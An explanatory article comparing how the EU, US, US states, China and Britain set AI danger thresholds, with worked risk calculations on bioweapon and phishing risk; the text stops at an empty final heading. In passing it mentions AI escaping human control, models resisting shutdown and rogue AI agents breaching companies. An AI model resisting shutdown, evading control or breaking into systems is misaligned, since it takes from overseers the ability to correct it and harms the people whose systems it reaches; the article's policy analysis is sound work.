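# Why governments set their AI danger thresholds where they do

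## What is an AI danger threshold?

An AI danger threshold is a level of computing power, capability, risk or harm at which a government says something must change, from adding a test to halting development. Most thresholds concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, ministers declared that they intended to identify the points at which such models would pose severe risks without safeguards (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

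Governments have since set very different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in a stricter class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The United States tests models' hacking ability in secret under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). In China, President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Two months later, the Chinese standards committee TC260 made this a principle of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The technology is much the same in all three places, so its properties alone cannot explain why the thresholds differ.

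### The parts of a threshold

Every complete threshold has four parts: something to measure, a cutoff on that measure, someone who decides whether a model has crossed it, and a consequence.

A hypothetical country's parliament, worried about the power grid, passes a rule about AI models that can break into a simulated electricity company's network without human help. If a model succeeds in three or more of ten attempts, its developer must delay its release for 60 days while grid operators repair the weaknesses. A national testing institute runs the attempts. The measure is the rate of successful break-ins, the cutoff is three in ten, the institute decides whether a model has reached it, and the consequence is the 60-day delay.

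Parliament could weaken this rule without changing the cutoff. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent, well over the cutoff, will still score two or fewer by chance in about one test in six. If parliament lets the developer do the testing, and the developer runs the test three times and submits the lowest score, that model will get under the cutoff about two times in five. Parliament could also replace the 60-day hold with a letter to the ministry, and the cutoff would then matter very little. So two countries that publish the same cutoff may have quite different thresholds.

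The question of who decides has drawn the most criticism in practice. Under the US order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, with government agencies keeping the final say. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to sit just below it, but also means the public could not tell if the agency quietly moved it.

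Companies have also been criticized for setting and applying their own thresholds. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), Newman, Raman and colleagues objected that Google alone had decided how to determine its threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. Many specialists share this concern. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement with the highest average score, 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. The experts firmly rejected leaving companies alone to set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). The survey did not include a question on whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett, Choi and colleagues concede that the questions may have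 implied that they are.

Some official thresholds lack several of the four parts. The human-control principle in the Chinese framework calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under control, but it specifies no test of control and no minimum degree of it. The principle is clear enough about what the government fears, but an official could not use it to decide whether a particular model may go on sale.

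### What a threshold can measure

Thresholds fall into four kinds, depending on what they measure. The easiest measures to take tend to be the least directly related to the damage governments want to avoid.

A *training compute threshold* is based on the amount of calculation used to build a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European figure is 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach it in less than twelve days. An earlier US order, since rescinded, used a figure ten times as high. The great advantage of this method is that developers can forecast compute before training starts. Its weakness is that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a rougher one to the harm it might cause. A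 developer with more efficient methods can build a dangerous model below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Experts in the 2024 survey disagreed more about whether any threshold should be based on compute than about any other statement.

A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024, companies used such thresholds but regulators did not. That changed with the US order of 2026. Capability is a more direct measure of danger than compute, but testers can misjudge it. They may underestimate a model that fails a test but would succeed if someone prompted it differently or gave it better tools, or overestimate one that passes because it memorised similar problems in training.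 Capability also leaves out much of what determines whether an ability leads to disaster, such as how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared.

A *risk threshold* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, the relevant quantity is often marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by existing tools and models. A government might say that a new model must not raise the yearly chance of a given kind of attack by more than a stated number of percentage points. Such a rule addresses what people care about, and it lets a government compare cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale. But nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably. Koessler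 and colleagues recommend a compromise in which risk thresholds help set capability thresholds, which then guide most day-to-day decisions. Whether the available estimates are good enough even for that is discussed below.

A *harm threshold* is based on the amount of damage, in lives or money. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for capabilities that carried a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. He used these figures to choose in advance which capabilities deserve a threshold, which makes them close to a risk threshold. A government could also introduce new rules when actual damage reaches a sum of this kind. It would then need no forecast, but it would act only after the damage had happened, and it might still have to establish that AI was the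 cause.

### Rules at home and red lines abroad

A government can set a threshold for its own developers or for another state. It can use the law to demand test results from its own developers, send inspectors and impose fines, but with another state it has to rely on what it can observe and on persuasion or threats. A red line is a threshold that a government declares unacceptable to cross, usually with a threatened or implied response. A red line can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, whereas a domestic cutoff can work even if it is secret.

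AI specialists do not agree on what the term means. Schuett and colleagues use it for model capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever safeguards a company put in place. In diplomacy, the term concerns the conduct of states, and this is the sense that matters for relations between them.

The same government can set the two thresholds at different levels, as the US did in 2026. At home, the June order sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give officials access to the most capable hacking models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. The order disclaims any power to require a licence. US policy towards China is stricter on advanced AI chips, which Chinese buyers need an American licence to obtain, and the Commerce Department tightened access further in November. It is vaguer on military AI. That same week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that no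 major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

This understanding is a line between states, though both sides drew it together. Its measure is human involvement, but Bessent's account leaves the other three parts open: which operations are "major", who would judge a breach and what would follow. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

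Chinese policy shows a similar gap between the treatment of domestic and foreign AI. TC260's framework makes promoting AI innovation the first task and recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where developers may make mistakes. In the same month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Chen called for stronger AI security in response, so this was a warning and not yet a red line. It still suggests that a model's country of origin affects how dangerous officials consider it.

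### Threat perception, reference points and if-then commitments

*Threat perception* is a government's judgement of how able and how willing another actor is to harm it. Officials may worry more about a hacking tool in a rival's hands than about the same tool in an ally's, because they think the rival is more willing to use it against them. A government that expects a rival to grow much stronger may consider preventive action, which means acting now out of fear of that future strength, even though no attack is imminent. Most research on these judgements concerns nuclear weapons, conventional forces and cyber operations, so applying it to AI is an inference wherever nobody has studied AI directly.

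A *reference point* is the state of affairs from which a decision-maker counts outcomes as gains or losses. Suppose a country's AI developers once led their rivals by two years and now lead by one. Officials whose reference point is the old lead see a one-year loss, while those whose reference point is equality see a one-year gain. The first group may be more willing to take risks to restore the old lead, even though both face the same facts. Psychologists have found that people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

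An *if-then commitment* is a promise made in advance to take a stated measure if AI reaches a stated condition. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. If a model's advice could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of releasing a catastrophic weapon, its developer must make sure that determined users cannot extract the advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. A developer who cannot do this must not deploy the model, or even store it. Part of the appeal is political, because people can sign even if they disagree about whether such a model is coming. Those who expect it soon want the safeguards, and those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little beyond the tests. The commitment is easiest to keep while the condition is distant. Agreeing to it does not settle whether the threshold will be durable,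 meaning that it stays where it was set and still triggers the promised measure once AI approaches or passes it.

### Five possible explanations

One explanation for why governments choose different thresholds is *calculated risk*. On this account, officials estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, weigh them against the benefits of AI, and set the threshold where expected harm starts to outweigh the benefits. If so, thresholds should change when the estimates do. The *reference points* explanation instead predicts that governments react to changes from what they regard as normal, even when the absolute level of danger is low.

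Two further explanations concern relations between states. *Baseline insecurity* is how threatened a state feels before a new AI capability appears. An insecure state may object to a rival's progress earlier than a secure one would. *Doubtful attribution* is a government's uncertainty, after a suspected attack, about who carried it out, whether AI was used, or what the attacker intended. Each of these doubts could make a threshold harder to enforce.

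The last candidate is the *salient incident*, an event vivid enough to draw the attention of leaders and the public to a danger. A government that acts soon after such an incident may not be responding to it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed its voluntary testing scheme in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. But the order of 2 June had already given officials 60 days to design the scheme, so they may have been meeting that deadline, which fell at the start of August.

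## Where have governments drawn their lines so far?

Governments disagree on both what to measure and where to set the cutoff. The European Union and several American states measure training compute. The US federal government tests hacking ability, and China's most precise rules concern the content of a model's answers. Britain has no law on frontier models.

| Rule | Measure | Cutoff | Consequence | Official reason | Status in December 2026 |
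|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Large-scale accidents, weapons, loss of control | In force |
| US order of 2023 | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the Commerce Department | National security | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, developer's revenue | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million a year | Published safety plans, incident reports | Catastrophic misuse or malfunction | In force |
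| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar, with faster incident reports | Catastrophic harm | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Secret | Up to 30 days' early government access, voluntary | Cyber defence, US leadership in AI | Active; framework unpublished |
| China's rules for public chatbots | Share of acceptable answers | At least 90 percent in a sample | Needed for public launch | National security, social order | In force |
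| China's draft export controls | Type of technology | 23 listed technologies | Export restrictions | Preventing misuse | Draft |

### Compute lines and the models of their day

Once a model passes the European cutoff of 10^25 operations, or it is clear that it will, its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" unless the developer shows that it is an exception. It can also apply this label to a model below the cutoff, for example because many businesses use it. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft, but they do not need permission to release them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and as a last resort it can order a model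 off the market.

The Act's preamble justifies using compute as a relevant approximation of capability at the time the law was written. It also says the Commission should adjust the threshold as methods and hardware improve.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training runs, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because officials feared such models could help people make biological weapons. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

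When these two compute lines were set, the EU's already applied to the leading models, while the American one would apply only to their successors. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so this comparison rests on estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that makes such estimates, puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The American line was about five times that level, and no known model had reached it. European negotiators settled on their line less than six weeks after the American one, at about half of GPT-4's level. The Commission said at the time that this line covered GPT-4 and probably Google's new Gemini.

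The American figure of 10^26 remained in use after the order ended. State senator Scott Wiener used it in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. By then the largest models exceeded the figure, which had been well above every model in 2023. Epoch's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, are several times 10^26.

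The European threshold has also come to cover models further behind the frontier. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year, even if legislators never change it, and becomes a worse guide to which models are at the frontier.

California's law deals with this partly by adding a second measure, annual revenue. Any developer above the compute line has some duties, such as publishing a report when it releases a model, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law's findings cite AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers,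 but the law doesn't give the state power to stop a release.

New York followed California with the RAISE Act. The first version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite dropped the ban. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has since become the third state with a law of this type. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

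### Executive Order 14409

The federal compute line had been gone for more than a year when Trump's order of 2 June 2026 replaced it with a test of what models can do. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) share the work of building a secret benchmark, a standard set of tests that lets officials compare models' hacking abilities.

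Under the arrangement, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the government can have up to 30 days of early access, ahead of other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Banks, hospitals and utilities could then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before it becomes widely available.

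Officials gave two kinds of reason for the order. Its opening section describes advanced AI as a source of national strength that also raises new security concerns, and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also lists stronger cybersecurity and continued American leadership among the order's aims. Neither text explains how much hacking ability is too much.

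The order is somewhat unclear about how much the NSA director decides. The Federal Register text directs the departments to "determine the threshold" for covered models, then assigns "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. On a narrow reading, the director only sets the cutoff. The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as also giving the director the final decision on individual models, so it objects to the lack of outside checks. It also objects that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write some.

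The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that had been testing models since the Biden administration. It does require the departments to consult CAISI's parent institute, NIST. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that CAISI had recently announced new testing agreements with developers, then had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order.

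The chosen agencies suit the measure, which is a benchmark of hacking ability. It does not test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or whether it would resist being shut down. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift here from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

The White House did not publish the voluntary framework that the departments finished in August. Observers had expected to see it because the order makes the benchmark secret but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that much of the industry did not know which models it covered. According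 to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit near-final models.

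This definition does not select models by danger alone. "State of the art" is a relative standard, so a model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year, even though it is as good at hacking as before. A model above a fixed compute threshold, by contrast, stays above it. The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. If a closed model and an open one were equally good at hacking, only the closed one would go through the review, even though the developer of the open one could not withdraw it after release.

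The last part of the threshold, the consequence of meeting it, is contested. On paper, a developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have required a licence without a statute, and the order invokes none. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

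The government has had other ways to apply pressure. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials approved in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The centre is a frequent critic of the administration, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Still, these events are good evidence that a developer would be unwise to assume it can decline to take part without consequences just because the order sets no penalty.

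A separate agreement, signed with Trump on 29 September by six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has no cutoff for models. It includes independent audits and protections against AI getting into systems without permission (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

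### The bills in Congress and the 50-person line

Three bills would give federal powers a firmer legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law by early December.

The proposals differ most in what a developer must do before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for each advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and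 developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act would also allow a new kind of threshold. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. A harmless model could breach such a limit if it improved too much on its predecessor. Hashim and colleagues think that this power, together with the power to require human oversight, would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They say the bill's main weakness is that, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

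FRONTIER has changed considerably since July, when Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the original with Trahan among the cosponsors. That version sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's new version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

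Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, federal officials could block a model if it posed a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to show that the threat was imminent and that nothing else could prevent it. The bill would bar states from enforcing tougher safety laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this an "absurdly high bar" and argued that passing no law would be safer.

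Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had taken the figures directly from California law. SB 53 does define a catastrophic risk with the same two figures and almost the same wording, including the requirement that the harm arise from a single incident.

California's figures changed over several drafts, and later texts copied earlier ones with adjustments. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, covered "mass casualties", without giving a number, and damage of at least $500 million. An early 2025 version of SB 53 set the thresholds at more than 100 casualties and more than $1 billion in damage. New York's legislature passed nearly the same thresholds that June. California then lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 people and kept the damage threshold, and New York adopted California's definition when it rewrote its act.

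Little evidence suggests that legislators calculated either figure. SB 53's findings do not explain how legislators chose them. With the property limit at $1 billion, a limit of 100 people equates one death or serious injury with $10 million of property, and a limit of 50 equates it with $20 million. If legislators had worked out the two figures together, they would presumably have changed both or explained why they changed only one. Negotiation and borrowing seem a better explanation, although drafters may have made calculations they never published.

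Copying the figures also changed their legal effect. In California, they define the risks that a large developer must address in its public safety plan. If a model threatens 40 people, the developer may leave that risk out of its plan, but the state loses no power to act. Under Anthropic's draft, the federal government could not use its new blocking power against that model. Cimino said the draft would not stop the government from using other tools, and acknowledged that it may be "time to re-evaluate thresholds".

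### China's numbers and lists

China has numerical cutoffs for AI, though they mostly concern what models say. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from TC260, the committee behind the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, describes the test. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank and checks the answers for 31 kinds of problem, from incitement to subvert the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

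This threshold is more complete than those of most Western governments because it has a measure, a cutoff and a consequence, all of them public. But a model could pass with a perfect score and still be able to break into a power company's network. China relies on the advisory governance framework for such dangers. The framework's second version, from September 2025, proposed grading risks by where a system is used, its level of intelligence and how widely it is used, but neither it nor the third version gives a number at which a developer must stop.

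On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed the country's newest line, export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. They would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

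Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft suggests that the government cares about who controls the technology as well as what it can do. A foreign customer could use a restricted model running on servers in China, where the provider can cut off access, but would face controls on running the same model abroad.

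### Britain's missing thresholds

Britain has one of the world's leading government testing bodies, the AI Security Institute, but has not said what test result would be unacceptable. The House of Commons business committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that the country has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. So if the institute reports that a model has become much better at hacking, no law requires the developer or a minister to respond.

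The British government has been reluctant to legislate. At the Labour Party conference, AI minister Kanishka Narayan argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Narayan said that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. Developers may train on material that they own or license, and those who use other material risk a civil lawsuit from its owners.

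Copyright would be an odd substitute for a danger threshold, because it depends on where a model's training data came from rather than on what the model can do. It also does little to restrict models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, in the English courts, Getty had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

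## Can a calculation of risk explain where the lines fall?

Some differences between thresholds fit the calculated-risk explanation, in which governments draw the line where expected harm outweighs the benefits of AI and the cost of safeguards. President Biden's 2023 order set a stricter compute threshold for biological models, and Europe and California put their heaviest duties on the largest models. The US government began testing models' ability to break into networks when they became good at it.

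Governments may set their thresholds by calculating risk even if those thresholds differ. Two governments could use the same method and agree on what a model can do, but still reach different thresholds. A country with a large AI industry loses more by delaying a release than a country with none, and a country whose hospitals run on old software has more to fear from a hacking tool.

### A worked example

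An official who reasons this way would require a safeguard when

(p − q) × D × V > C

Here p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe without the safeguard and q the probability with it. D is the number of deaths, V is what the government will spend to prevent one death, and C is the yearly cost of the safeguard, including any benefits of AI that it holds back.

Biological weapons are one of the few AI dangers for which researchers have published probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters with strong records how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza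 virus. That second estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers also kept their models closed and resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen their customers and orders.

The safeguards therefore cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum that counts, they would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or $8.3 million per death. At that rate, the safeguards are worth about $7.1 billion a year.

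Suppose they cost $2 billion a year, and that their benefit grows in proportion to the share of non-experts whom AI enables to make the virus. (Both assumptions are for illustration.) The safeguards then pay for themselves once that share reaches 14 percent, so that is where a calculating government would put its capability threshold. The threshold moves a long way if the experts' probabilities are wrong by a factor of ten:

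| Probabilities | Yearly value of safeguards if AI enables half of non-experts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | $0.7 billion | None: the safeguards never pay for themselves |
| As the experts gave them | $7.1 billion | 14 percent of non-experts |
| Ten times higher | $71 billion | 1.4 percent of non-experts |

An error of that size is quite possible. Righetti estimated the risk from lone attackers by multiplying the number of people with relevant training by the shares who could make a virus, would escape detection and would try, and then by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. If AI taught an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus like influenza, and also helped with planning, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. But the 90 percent range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 percent, nearly a ninetyfold spread.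 One input that testing a model cannot establish is the share of science graduates who would try in a given year, which he puts at about three in 100 million before AI and twice that with it.

The threshold also depends on the expected deaths and the cost of safeguards. Righetti's central figure for deaths in such an epidemic is 2.5 million, which would lower the threshold in the example from 14 percent to under 1 percent. With the example's original death estimate, a government that expected the safeguards to cost $5 billion would set the threshold at 35 percent. This flexibility weakens the explanation, because some combination of costs and probabilities will justify almost any line. The only ways to test it are to check the numbers officials used, if they publish them, or to see whether their thresholds change when the estimates do.

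In biology, the published US thresholds did not move as a calculation of risk would predict. The median expert thought the yearly risk would reach 1.5 percent, five times the baseline, if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. A government that followed these estimates would have tightened its rules on biology. But the US had revoked its special compute line for biological models three months earlier, and its 2026 order measures only hacking. This is only a partial test, because officials may have had secret estimates or preferred other controls, such as DNA screening.

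### Risk limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is probably the best-known number of this kind. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it starts from a target of no more than one accident caused by aircraft systems in every ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has 100 potential failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the target equally among them. The target has some basis in accident records, but the figure of 100 does not, and the training company Sassofia (2024) describes it as an arbitrary assumption. The assumption let engineers judge one part without first analysing the whole aircraft.

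Regulators also drop the calculation when they can't estimate the risk. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that the agency exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Evacuations happen for so many different reasons that nobody can work out how likely a given failure of this equipment is to matter.

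American nuclear regulators came closer to the full calculation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes how the commission's advisers drafted numerical safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours it generated. The advisers took the bottom of that range, 10, as the upper limit on delayed cancer deaths from the same amount of nuclear power, and proposed a goal of fewer than two. They would also have required further safety improvements that cost up to $1 million per cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death prevented. These sums correspond to V in the example above.

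The goals the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 are simpler. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to an average nearby person's existing risk of accidental death. Operating a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the local risk of fatal cancer. The commission notes that the policy is not a regulation, though it has influenced decisions about when existing plants need safety upgrades.

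Even in these industries, few regulators seem to have set their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most had reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. So governments can differ by a factor of 100,000 in how much danger they accept, even where they understand the technology well. The tenfold gap between the European and American compute thresholds is small by comparison.

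### Why risk estimates should inform AI thresholds but not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues propose applying this tradition to AI in three steps. A regulator or company first sets a limit on risk. Analysts then trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm and identify the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check models against it. Righetti's study is an attempt at the second step.

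A government that sets its hacking and biology thresholds separately, with no common limit, may tolerate far more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a developer to decide, after testing, that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable.

They do not want the risk estimate alone to determine where the threshold falls, because nobody can yet make it reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who wants to misuse them, so neither has all the information needed. A strict limit on estimated risk would also give developers a reason to produce low estimates. A company might therefore have good reason to keep a capability threshold that a risk estimate suggests is too lax, if it distrusts the estimate or the capability brings large benefits.

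Calculating marginal risk also requires choosing a baseline to compare the model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines. If a developer compares each new model only with the last one, and each raises the yearly risk by 10 percent, every increase looks small, but the risk more than doubles after eight releases.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes making probability part of the threshold. It found that companies' hacking thresholds mostly work as yes-or-no cutoffs and rely on vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant". OpenAI's early safety framework had suggested a numerical test, under which a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. The company later removed the test, and the reason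 is not known.

Their alternative uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables where each variable's probability depends on the ones that feed into it. They illustrate it with phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over passwords or money. The variables include how convincing the messages are, how skilled the attacker is and how often defences catch the attack.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose 30 percent of AI-written messages are convincing, and that convincing messages succeed 10 percent of the time and others 2 percent. The overall success rate is 4.4 percent. If a new model makes 60 percent of messages convincing, the rate rises to 6.8 percent. A government with a line at 5 percent would act on the new model but not the old one. If better filters halved both success rates, the new model's overall rate would fall to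 3.4 percent, putting it below the line even though the model itself had not changed.

This is a method for building thresholds, and it still needs data. Figures on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and many come from security companies, which may exaggerate threats to sell their products. A government also cannot use the network to decide whether to choose 5 percent rather than 2 or 10. Jackson and colleagues write that deciding what is intolerable "remains a societal, not statistical, challenge".

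### What the specialists prefer

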